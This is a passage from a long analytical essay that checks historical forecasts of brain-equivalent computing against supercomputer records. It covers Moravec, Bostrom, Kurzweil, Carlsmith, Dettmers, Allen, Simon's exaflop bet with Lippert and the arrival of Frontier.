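Moravec thought software would improve as hardware did, because it had before. Vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, complicated patches of grey at 10, and roads at 100. Programs that read printed text appeared as common computers reached 10 MIPS, and ones that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100. He attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to cheaper machines and shared their budgets among more people, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

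Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, while movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. He predicted that the water would cover the peaks within about half a century.

Hanson, an economist, objected that the examples of vision, speech and chess came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they saw them as limited by computing power. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help much. Moravec replied that most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether the gathering of that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in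 extreme cases but held that, at the time, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

Moravec tested the idea with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the price of computing power halves each year. They succeed in year 20. If their employer fires all but ten and spends the savings on faster machines, the remaining ten have enough computing power in year 14. Moravec didn't believe they could finish by then, because ten people couldn't do enough trial and error. This weakens his forecast considerably, because if progress also depends on the amount of experimenting, knowing when the hardware will be fast enough doesn't tell us when the software will be ready. Hanson pointed out that the model needed another equation, which Moravec didn't have, relating progress to the number of researchers and their computing power.

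Moravec anticipated the current split between training AI and running it. He suggested that factories might train robots' software on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's own computing power, then copy the results into every robot. For a robot at his brain threshold, the training machine would run at 10^17 operations per second and perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. Copying also undercuts his argument about expensive computers. He had compared the price of a supercomputer with the cost of one person, but if developers can copy what the machine learns, they can spread its price over millions of copies. Companies now devote whole data centres to AI for roughly this reason.

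### Bostrom's range

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would plausibly arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his lower threshold but based his dates on supercomputers. His upper threshold was 10^17, which would allow a computer to simulate every neuron individually. Supercomputers would reach 10^17 in about 2015 if their speed doubled every 12 months, or 2024 if it doubled every 18. The lower threshold is a thousand times smaller, or about ten doublings, so supercomputers would reach it in roughly 2005 or 2009.

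Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 for each neuron, which he thought too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom argued that if engineers have to build a whole artificial brain before they can work out how to simplify its parts, they can write such programs only after they have human-level AI. The first human-level machine might then need 10^17 operations per second, and later ones much less.

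Bostrom expected software to come partly from neuroscience, and thought researchers might understand the brain's basic principles well enough within about 15 years. When that period ended in 2013, they still didn't know how the brain learns. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom said in a 2008 postscript that he didn't put the probability of superintelligence by his forecast date above one half.

### Other ways to set the threshold

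Scaling up from the retina assumes that engineers know everything the retina does. If it does more than find edges and motion, the starting figure of 10^9 is too low. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that some estimates based on neural-network models of retinal neurons are higher. He gives little weight to these estimates, and not much to the method in general, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

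A forecaster can count signals without knowing what a circuit is for. The method multiplies the number of connections by the average number of signals each carries per second and by the operations needed to process one signal. Sandberg did this for the cortex. He assumed that its cells form about 10^8 groups and that each group connects to about 1 percent of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second and one instruction per signal, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the whole brain. At an average of one signal a second, it needs only 10^14.

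Moravec objected that counts like this measure the brain's activity rather than its results. Two circuits can switch equally often but do very different amounts of useful work. His objection is a good one if engineers can get the same results more efficiently, but they must first find a way to do so.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and relied most on this kind of reasoning. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to reproduce the signalling and learning in the brain that matter for performing tasks. He saw reasons to expect a figure above or below that range, and thought the reasons for a lower one were stronger. He also warned that his way of finding experts may have favoured people who lean towards low estimates.

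Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated about 10^21 by modelling neurons in more detail. A neuron receives most of its signals through branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce their own electrical spikes. Dettmers argued that this makes a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network, a type of neural network often used to recognise images. His estimate relied heavily on the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons and some cells with more than 100,000 synapses each. He called his figure a lower bound because it left out the contribution of proteins and genes, and he concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress driven by machines, was unlikely this century.

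Part of the gap between Dettmers's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from the choice of algorithm. Dettmers acknowledged that a simpler approximation reproduces the electrical activity of neurons accurately enough for brain simulations. He used convolution, which takes far more computation, because programmers know how to train a network built from it. His figure is therefore better evidence of how much computation one way of imitating a brain takes than of the minimum needed. Separately, dendrites could still add enough computation to push the threshold above 10^14.

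Physics puts a rough ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If replacing the brain's work takes no more than one FLOP per erased bit, the ceiling is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed such limits, although he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Dettmers's figure is within a factor of seven of this ceiling. A brain doing that much arithmetic would have to work at close to the best efficiency physics allows, so his model probably uses more operations than the brain's work requires.

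Carlsmith gave a less than 10 percent chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He only briefly discussed communication within the brain as another possible basis for an estimate.

### The disagreement in years

The table shows how far each threshold shifts the date of hardware parity from that for 10^14, using the two growth factors from the TOP500 record. It also gives the year the fastest machine on the list passed each threshold on Linpack.

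| Threshold (operations per second) | Basis | Shift at 1.9 a year | Shift at 1.4 a year | Passed by the fastest listed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neurons (1988) | 3.6 years earlier | 6.8 years earlier | 2002 |
| 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume (1998) | none | none | 2005 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure (2020) | 3.6 years later | 6.8 years later | 2008 |
| 10^17 | Every neuron simulated individually | 10.8 years later | 20.5 years later | 2018 |
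| 10^21 | Each neuron as a small network | 25.1 years later | 47.9 years later | not yet |

The lowest and highest thresholds, 10^13 and 10^17, are 14 years apart at the old growth rate and 27 at the slower recent one. The slowdown matters most for Dettmers's threshold, which requires a machine about 450 times faster than LineShine. Supercomputers would reach it in about 2036 at the old rate and 2045 at the recent one.

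### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's and Bostrom's predictions about supercomputers were fairly accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10^13 operations per second, at a lower price and an earlier date than *Mind Children* predicted. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, seven years into the decade Moravec had allowed. Supercomputers reached Bostrom's upper threshold in 2018, between his two dates of 2015 and 2024.

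None of these crossings produced a machine that could think like a person. By 2004, several supercomputers had passed Moravec's 1988 threshold, but the self-navigating vehicles he was helping to develop had onboard computers that ran about 10^9 operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. By the time Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, AlphaGo Zero played Go far better than any person but could do nothing else. Moravec had said that researchers wouldn't get to use such machines for AI, so the early crossings don't refute him.

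Moravec's own test is whether a $1,000 computer can match the brain's computing power by 2030. Carlsmith gives a speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, an Nvidia chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. For $1,000 to buy that speed by 2030, speed per dollar had to grow tenfold in ten years, or by a factor of 1.26 a year. AI Impacts' faster growth factor of 1.78 gives a $1,000 chip in about 2024, while its slower one of 1.16 gives about 2036. His hardware date therefore looks roughly right, but the V100 reaches 10^14 only in 16-bit arithmetic, and it holds at most 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less memory than Moravec thought a brain-equivalent machine would need.

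AI systems improved greatly during the decade Moravec had picked. But the language models behind much of that improvement came from very large training runs, so cheap computers alone can't explain the timing. Moravec also expected people to need some time after parity. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities for 2040, which is still in the future. The same article predicted that 2010 would bring human-sized robots with lizard-like minds that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2010 shops sold small robots that vacuumed floors, but none that could do the other chores.

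## Kurzweil's supercomputer chart

Moravec based his forecast on when brain-equivalent computers would become cheap. Kurzweil also followed prices, but he charted the power of the most expensive machines as well. His chart, "Growth in Supercomputer Power," appears in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he forecasts that by about 2045 technological change will be fast enough to transform human life irreversibly. He calls that transformation the Singularity.

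The chart plots the speeds of leading supercomputers by year on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil fitted such a line and extended it to two speeds he considered enough to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. The line reaches 10^16 calculations per second in about 2013, enough for functional simulation, which means reproducing what each brain region does without copying its cells. It reaches 10^19 in about 2025, enough to simulate the individual neurons.

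Speed grows a thousandfold between those dates, so the line rises by a factor of 1,000^(1/12), or 1.78, a year. That is slightly slower than the top machine on the TOP500, whose speed grew by an average factor of 1.91 a year until 2012. The line extends back to 10^14 in 2005, the year the fastest listed machine passed that speed.

Kurzweil's text is a little more optimistic than his chart. He cites IBM's plan for a machine called Blue Gene/P that would run at 10^15 calculations per second in 2007. If performance then grew by a factor of 1.78 a year, it would reach 10^16 in 2011. However, IBM's figure was a planned speed, not a Linpack result, and no listed machine passed 10^15 until 2008.

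### Where the thresholds came from

For functional simulation, Kurzweil collected three cases in which engineers had written software to do the job of a small piece of the brain. He scaled each one up to the whole brain.

| Piece of the brain | Calculations per second | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-processing part of the retina | 10^9 | 75,000 (weight) | about 10^14 |
| Regions that locate sounds | 10^11 | 1,000 (neurons) | about 10^14 |
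| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^7 (neurons) | about 10^15 |

Kurzweil took the retina figure from Moravec but counted only the part of the retina that processes images, which is about a fifth of its thickness and which he put at 0.02 grams. A retina of about 11 square centimetres would have closer to 0.11 grams of such tissue, which lowers the estimate for the brain to about 1.4 × 10^13. The figure for sound comes from Lloyd Watts, who wrote software that imitates parts of the auditory system, and the cerebellum figure comes from a simulation at the University of Texas.

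Kurzweil thought that the similar answers supported the method, but they are weaker support than they look because all three calculations rest on the same assumption. Each scales up from a region that engineers already understood well enough to imitate, as if the rest of the brain did a similar amount of computation per neuron. If the poorly understood regions do much more, all three estimates are too low.

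Kurzweil then set the threshold at 10^16, ten times his highest estimate, to be conservative. With performance growing by a factor of 1.78 each year, each extra factor of ten delays the predicted date by only four years.

The higher threshold comes from counting signals. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19

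The thousand calculations per signal are meant to capture the complicated behaviour of dendrites and other parts of the cell. Kurzweil thought this level of detail might be necessary for "uploading", or copying a particular person's memories and personality into a machine. He didn't think it necessary for human-level intelligence.

The signal rate is the easiest number to question. Kurzweil derived it from the roughly five milliseconds a connection needs to reset, so it is close to a maximum. If the average connection carries one signal a second, the low rate Sandberg considered, the threshold falls to 10^17, which Summit passed in 2018. Kurzweil called 10^19 an upper bound, but Dettmers's later model of dendrites gave a figure a hundred times higher.

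### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected the line to continue because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that an evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so its results improve at least exponentially. He applied this law to both living things and technology. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper, and later engineers used those computers to design better ones.

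Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 machines from the 20th century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The improvement continued through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He called each one a paradigm. A paradigm improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and the pressure to find a replacement grows as it matures. He expected the shrinking of flat chips to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to become the sixth paradigm.

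He also saw the growth itself speeding up. By his reckoning, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. The appendix tries to derive this. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to power:

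V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially. He then adds the resources that society spends on computing, *N*, and assumes that these also grow exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now arrives in proportion to *N* times *V*, and the solution has an exponential inside an exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on the claim that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge. If easy improvements come first, so that dW/dt is proportional to W^a with *a* less than one, growth is slower than exponential. With *a* equal to one half and constant resources, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil set aside as implausible values of *a* above one, which give infinite knowledge on a finite date, but he left out values below one,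 which describe a field where each advance makes the next one harder.

The appendix also fits an accelerating curve to the price data. On that curve, the annual growth factor rises from 1.78 in 2000 to 2.14 in 2023, when $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second. For 2020 the curve gives about 10^15, but at Carlsmith's price for Nvidia's V100 chip, $1,000 bought only about 10^13 that year. Data-centre chips sell at a premium, so the comparison overstates the shortfall, but prices clearly fell more slowly than the curve required. Supercomputer growth also slowed, contrary to Kurzweil's prediction, with the annual growth factor for the top-ranked machine falling from 1.91 to 1.41.

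If growth in computer performance does not accelerate, underestimating the computing power needed to match the brain causes a much longer delay. Kurzweil wrote that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about 21. If performance grows by a steady factor of 1.41 a year, those delays become 20 and 60 years.

### Why human-level AI came later, in 2029

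Kurzweil wrote that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and that understanding the "software of intelligence" mattered even more. He therefore did not forecast that machines would think when the line crossed 10^16. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of hardware by around 2020 and the software to take about ten years longer. Computers would then pass his conversation test, a version of the Turing test, by 2029.

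Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of brain measurements were doubling about as fast, and that researchers quickly turned such data into working models. AI Impacts points out that he never measured this progress against the hardware trend, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Even a scan that records every connection in a piece of tissue can also leave researchers unsure what the tissue computes.

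Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the Singularity on a separate calculation about the total supply of computing. He estimated that all living human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second. He expected the world's factories to produce that much new computing power each year by the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. He chose the later date because he thought the computing power produced in the early 2030s would not expand intelligence enough. AI Impacts found no clear reason why a billion was the right multiple, or why adding computing power equal to that of all human brains every year would not already be disruptive.

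Kurzweil's forecast is harder to refute than the simpler claim that speed alone produces thought. His supercomputer chart gives dates only for when hardware will match the brain's computing capacity, and those dates can be checked against the actual performance of supercomputers.

### How the two dates turned out

The K computer in Kobe, Japan, ranked first on the TOP500 in November 2011 with 10.5 petaflop/s, just above 10^16. Kurzweil's date of 2013 was therefore about two years too late. Performance had followed his trend line for six years beyond his data, and using any version of the speed record would lead to the same conclusion.

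Whether a supercomputer reached 10^19 operations per second by Kurzweil's date depends on the numerical precision used. El Capitan had reached 16.7 exaflop/s in mixed precision by June 2025, in time for that date. In Linpack, which uses double precision, El Capitan led the list in November 2025 with less than a fifth of the threshold speed. A year later, LineShine was still 4.5 times too slow. If the top machine's speed grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, it will reach the threshold in 2031.

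Kurzweil didn't say how many digits a "calculation" must carry. If his forecast concerns the trend, it failed, because he drew the line through the speeds of scientific supercomputers, which are measured in 64-bit arithmetic. Switching to shorter numbers only at the end of the line, where they help the forecast, makes the comparison inconsistent, because a line drawn through mixed-precision speeds from the start would have been higher throughout.

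If the question is whether hardware for simulating neurons now exists, counting calculations on shorter numbers may be fair, since signals between neurons are noisy and a model of them probably doesn't need 16 significant digits. But the simulation also needs enough memory. Kurzweil estimated that storing the state of every connection would take 10^18 bits, or about 125 petabytes. El Capitan has less than 6 petabytes, so it falls short of his memory estimate even where it passes the speed threshold.

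The choice of arithmetic shifts the date by only a few years, but that is enough to turn a wrong prediction into a correct one, so the 2025 date provides little support for the method. The 2013 date is better evidence, but only about hardware. Fifteen years after the K computer passed 10^16, nobody has built a functional simulation of all the brain's regions.

### The S-curve objection

A common objection to charts like Kurzweil's is that exponential growth always ends. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food, and their numbers then level off. The standard formula for such growth is the logistic curve, where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the initial growth rate and *t₀* the time when growth is halfway to the ceiling:

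L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before *t₀* this is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives a simple result:

L / E = 1 − L / K

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, it is only 10 percent below the exponential. The table shows how this would look for a technology that starts out growing by a factor of 1.78 a year.

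| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Growth factor at that moment | Years from the 10 percent point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.77 | 4.2 before |
| 10% | 10% | 1.68 | none |
| 50% | 50% | 1.33 | 3.8 after |
| 90% | 90% | 1.06 | 7.6 after |

Nobody could see a 10 percent shortfall on a chart of supercomputers. Tianhe-2 was nearly twice as fast as its predecessor, Titan, so even a 50 percent shortfall could pass for an ordinary gap between record machines. Growth could look healthy and be almost over less than eight years later. So a forecaster can't use a good fit to past data, however long the record, to determine how far away the ceiling is.

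Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, applied them to history as a whole. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he gathered 13 lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the present and took the shrinking gaps between milestones as a measure of growing complexity. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic (S-shaped) curve and preferred the logistic. On that curve, complexity was already growing at its fastest, and change would slow from then on. Kurzweil used similar lists of milestones to argue that change was speeding up.

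Modis's general point about ceilings is sound, but his estimate of where this one lies is not very convincing. People who compile such lists remember recent events better than remote ones, which affects the gaps he measured. He also chose the logistic curve partly by common sense, and his fit implied that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. A curve for complexity in general does not show when growth in computer performance will slow.

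Engineers have tried to estimate the limit from physics instead. At the 2004 workshop *The Path to Extreme Supercomputing* in New Mexico, Erik DeBenedictis of Sandia National Laboratories estimated how far ordinary improvements could take a large supercomputer. He put the limit set by thermodynamics and reliability at a few exaflop/s, and the limit for machines built with microprocessors at tens of petaflop/s, because microprocessors used power with an efficiency of only about 1 percent. Later machines passed the lower limit with silicon transistors because designers made processors much more efficient. LineShine, at about 2 exaflop/s, is only now entering the range of the higher limit.

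### Do new technologies start new curves?

Kurzweil agreed that every technology follows an S-curve, but he argued that the next technology begins a new curve before the old one is exhausted, so successive S-curves add up to an exponential. He accepted that physics sets a final limit but thought it far too remote to matter. He cited the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) discusses this argument and notes Gordon Moore's remark that the chip industry's plans never reached more than two or three generations ahead. Such short plans may explain why warnings of an imminent end to progress kept failing, but they also mean that nobody can show in advance that a successor technology will be ready.

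A series of S-curves produces steady exponential growth only if each new technology raises the ceiling enough and arrives on time. To sustain growth of 1.78 times a year, a technology that lasts ten years must raise the ceiling about 316-fold. If the same improvement takes 20 years, the annual growth factor drops to 1.33. Kurzweil had only four past transitions between technologies as evidence, all of them successful, and he chose computing because it had done well.

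The forum post *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* makes the same complaint about his wider evidence, accusing him of cherry-picking technologies that fit the law. Commenters supplied others that had stalled, among them nuclear power, drug discovery and processor clock speed, which Kurzweil had expected to keep rising. Aircraft are a good example because no successor appeared, and the speed record for a manned aircraft dated from 1976. One reader replied that engineers could build a faster airliner but would find no market for it. Even so, a trend that stops for lack of buyers is still an exception to the law. Other readers defended Kurzweil on clock speed, arguing that he cared mostly about computing power per dollar and that newer chips did more work per clock cycle.

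Supercomputer speeds since 2012 are evidence against both the simplest S-curve and Kurzweil's answer to it. On a logarithmic scale, growth slowed to about half its earlier rate. A logistic curve whose growth rate has halved is halfway to its ceiling, so speed could at most have doubled from there. Instead it rose 125-fold, which does not fit Modis's kind of curve, with one ceiling near the slowdown.

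But no sixth paradigm took over before 2020 either. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, including El Capitan's processors. This is a step towards the three-dimensional circuits Kurzweil expected, but the chips are still silicon integrated circuits, not molecular devices. Growth continued because engineers improved integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm, and buyers paid for larger machines and more electricity. Kurzweil was right that speed would keep rising after the easy gains from smaller transistors ended, but the pace of growth fell, while his law required it to hold or increase.

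### Simon's three reasons

Horst Simon, an editor of the TOP500 and the director of a national supercomputing centre, objected to inferring machine thought from computing speed. In one of his slide sets, a slide headed "Why this simplistic view is wrong" follows the TOP500 projection, two of Kurzweil's charts of computing power, and Moravec's chart of computing power and "mental power".

Simon presented the slides on 12 October 2004, in the closing panel of *The Path to Extreme Supercomputing*. The Kurzweil charts he showed came from an earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so he was not responding to the supercomputer chart of 2005. The panel discussed how much supercomputing should change, and how fast. Another panellist, Sterling (2004), extended the TOP500 lines in *Roadmap and Change* to a Linpack speed of 10^21 FLOP/s in 2032. To reach that from the 40 teraflop/s of the leading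 machines in 2004, speed would have to grow by a factor of about 1.84 a year for 28 years. Simon did not object to projecting speeds, and did so in his own slides.

Simon first argued that the machines were unsuitable. They excelled at computing, which he counted as only one of the six or eight dimensions of human intelligence, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose list includes verbal, spatial, musical and social abilities. Neural networks have since weakened this objection. Language models process words using enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and other networks process pictures and music the same way, so a machine that only does arithmetic can evidently support abilities that don't look like arithmetic. Simon was right in a narrower sense that the hardware of 2004 was unsuitable, since chip designers later reorganised their products around the low-precision arithmetic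 that neural networks use.

Simon's next reason was a fundamental lack of mathematical models for cognitive processes, which he thought explained why nobody used the most powerful computers for cognitive tasks. This was accurate in 2004. He mentioned a Berkeley project on how signals from the retina map onto the visual cortex, and models of that kind were limited to about 100,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the brain. The lack of models also explains why little happened when the K computer passed Kurzweil's threshold for speed, since no one had a program of the mind to run on it.

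Simon's remaining reason was complexity. Scientists could not yet model turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, so he asked how they could hope to model thought. This comparison assumes that people need a theory of something before they can build it, but developers built language models without one. They chose a general type of network and trained it until it predicted text well, and they still can't fully explain how it works. In his last two reasons, Simon correctly identified what was missing but overestimated how much theory people would need to supply it.

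### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that running existing software faster isn't enough. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, their argument is that human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that science would have to accelerate massively to provide enough understanding by 2045.

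Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each discovery reveals further variation that needs explaining. This challenges the equations in Kurzweil's appendix, where more knowledge always brings new knowledge faster. In the appendix's notation, they were claiming that *a* is less than one for neuroscience. They also doubted that better brain scans would be enough. In their example, nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

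A week later Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book and had cited only an essay from 2001. His main argument against the brake was that the genome holds too little information to specify each of the brain's connections separately. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which by the book's estimate compress to between 30 and 100 million, while an adult brain's connections hold about a hundred million times as much. The brain must therefore follow a much simpler design with a great deal of repetition, and researchers need to understand only that design. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

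This answers the claim that every part of the brain needs its own explanation. It gives little indication of how long the work will take, because a short program can be very hard to find. One reader of the forum review agreed with Kurzweil about the program's length but added that the length doesn't show how easy the program would be to write or how much computing power it would need. Another pointed out that the genome works only inside a body, which acts as the language for the program, and that the brain also depends on a lifetime of experience. A compressed genome includes neither the body nor the experience.

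Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, denied that understanding the brain was necessary. Scanners might let people model and simulate a brain they don't understand, much as someone can copy a recording without being able to play the music. This is the duplication route from Allen's list. It avoids the complexity brake only if the scan captures everything that matters, and deciding what matters takes some understanding.

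AI Impacts concluded that the dispute depended on how fast useful understanding of the brain was growing, and that settling it would require better measures of progress in neuroscience. Allen and Greaves have been closer to right on that question so far. Scanners and databases have improved greatly, but neuroscientists have not produced the design for an artificial mind that Kurzweil expected in the 2020s.

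Most of the progress in AI came from building systems from scratch, the route that gets the least attention in the exchange. Training takes a lot of computing power and data but little knowledge of neurons, so the complexity brake barely slowed it. Kurzweil's date of 2029 may turn out to be closer to correct than Allen and Greaves thought possible. If it does, the reason will be one that his account of software did not include.

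## The forecasts of an exaflop machine

Much of the argument over Kurzweil's forecast was about software. Other forecasters took on the easier problem of predicting when a computer would first reach one exaflop/s. They had about 20 years of consistent TOP500 data and were looking less than ten years ahead, so extending the trend should have worked here if it worked anywhere.

### Meuer's date

In 2012 Hans Meuer told a meeting at the House of Lords in London that exaflop machines would be available by 2019. According to Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*, he said that the speed of the first-place machine was doubling every 13.2 months, which is a growth factor of 1.88 a year. Titan reached 17.59 petaflop/s that November, so an exaflop machine was 5.83 doublings away:

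13.2 months × log₂(1,000 / 17.59) = 77 months

Seventy-seven months from November 2012 is April 2019. Starting from the K computer's November 2011 score gives February 2019. Meuer's date therefore matches the old trend, with no allowance for a slowdown.

Meuer also said that an exaflop machine could simulate the human brain. He expected scientists to simulate a rat's brain, which he put at 100 million cells, within two years. He counted a human brain as 1,000 rat brains, scaling up in simple proportion as Moravec and Kurzweil did.

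The first exaflop machine arrived in May 2022, three years after the date on Meuer's trend line. The gap has since widened. If Titan's score of 17.59 petaflop/s had doubled every 13.2 months, as in Meuer's trend, it would reach about 119 exaflop/s after 168 months, in November 2026. LineShine's measured speed is 2.198 exaflop/s, less than a fiftieth of that.

Another of Meuer's forecasts was more accurate. He said every machine on the list would reach at least a petaflop/s within ten years, and this happened in June 2019. Growth at the bottom of the list had already slowed by then, but he had allowed about twice as long as the old trend required.

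Meuer had doubts about the trend himself, but they did not affect the date he forecast. He told the meeting that Moore's law was approaching its natural limit and that no one knew when it would get there. He suggested that quantum computing might allow supercomputers to keep improving.

### Simon's case against the straight line

In 2004 Horst Simon was still willing to project computing speeds. By May 2013 he doubted such projections, and gave a talk called "Why we need exascale and why we won't get there by 2020". Bashor (2014) published an interview about the talk, *Horst Simon*. Simon agreed that extrapolation used to work. Someone who predicted in 1992 when the first teraflop machine would appear had a good chance of being right, because growth came from Moore's law and from adding processors, and both were steady. But he thought a change in technology would now break the pattern, and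 he called "straight line" extrapolation over another 10 or 12 years wrong. Unlike the S-curve argument, his objection was based on specific engineering reasons.

He dated the start of the trouble to 2004, when chip designers could no longer keep raising clock speeds. A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. The power it uses for switching is roughly

power = C × V² × f

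where *C* is the capacitance of the circuits that switch (how much charge they take at a given voltage), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. For decades, smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so designers could raise the clock speed without producing more heat in the same area. But transistors leak current when the voltage gets too low. Once voltages almost stopped falling, a faster clock meant a hotter chip. Designers then had to get more speed by performing more operations at the same time.

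Simon's next reason was the total power supply. He said the most efficient system needed one to two megawatts per petaflop/s, so an exaflop machine would need one to two gigawatts. This estimate was too pessimistic even in 2013, because his figure fits the K computer but Titan needed only 0.47 megawatts per petaflop/s. An exaflop machine with Titan's efficiency would have drawn about 470 megawatts, still far more than any supercomputing centre could supply.

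Efficiency had been improving, but Simon considered this a one-time gain. He attributed it to a switch, around 2010, from ordinary processors to accelerators and other chips with many simple cores (units that each run their own instructions). Without another new technology, he said, "There is no more magic".

He also expected moving data to take more energy than calculating with it, even within one chip, and memory to grow much more slowly than computing speed. Finally, he worried that the Linpack benchmark would take too long to run. It already occupied a whole petaflop machine for 25 to 30 hours, and he thought an exaflop machine would need five or six days, more time than most managers would want to give up.

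### The bet with Lippert

Simon had already bet $1,000 in 2010 that no exaflop machine would exist by 2019. Thomas Lippert, who headed the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, took the other side and doubled the stakes in June 2011, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*. At that point they disagreed mostly about funding and organisation. Lippert was encouraged by three newly funded European projects. Simon complained that "Everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it", and thought that American agencies were coordinating badly and had too little money.

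By 2013 the terms of the bet were precise. Lippert would win if a machine had a measured performance above one exaflop/s by November 2019. Simon expected to win the $2,000 (or €2,000) but said he would rather lose and have the machine.

Simon won easily, as Summit led the November 2019 list with about 149 petaflop/s, far below the 1.4 exaflop/s on Meuer's trend line. Getov (2020), in *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?*, noted that the fastest machines were the same as in June. Even short-term forecasts were too optimistic. In June 2019, Sterling (2019), in *HPC Achievement and Impact*, thought it quite possible that an exaflop machine was less than two years away, but it took nearly three.

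Lippert could have claimed victory if the bet had allowed lower-precision arithmetic. In November 2018 Berkeley Lab (2018) announced that a team analysing climate data with a neural network had passed 10^18 operations per second. In the Nvidia-sponsored report *The Exascale Era Has Arrived*, Conway, Joseph and colleagues (2018) counted several programs on Summit that had reached this speed, using 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic for some of their work. But Meuer had drawn his trend through Linpack results, and Simon had named Linpack in the bet, so neither forecast covered these programs.

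### Frontier and the reasons that failed

insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024) dates Frontier's rise to first place to May 2022. Its first score was about 1.1 exaflop/s. After upgrades and tuning it now reaches 1.353 exaflop/s on 24.61 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 18 megawatts per exaflop/s. In 2013 Simon had described 20 to 30 megawatts as the most optimistic prediction for an exaflop machine in 2020. Frontier's designers therefore met the optimistic power target, but two years late.

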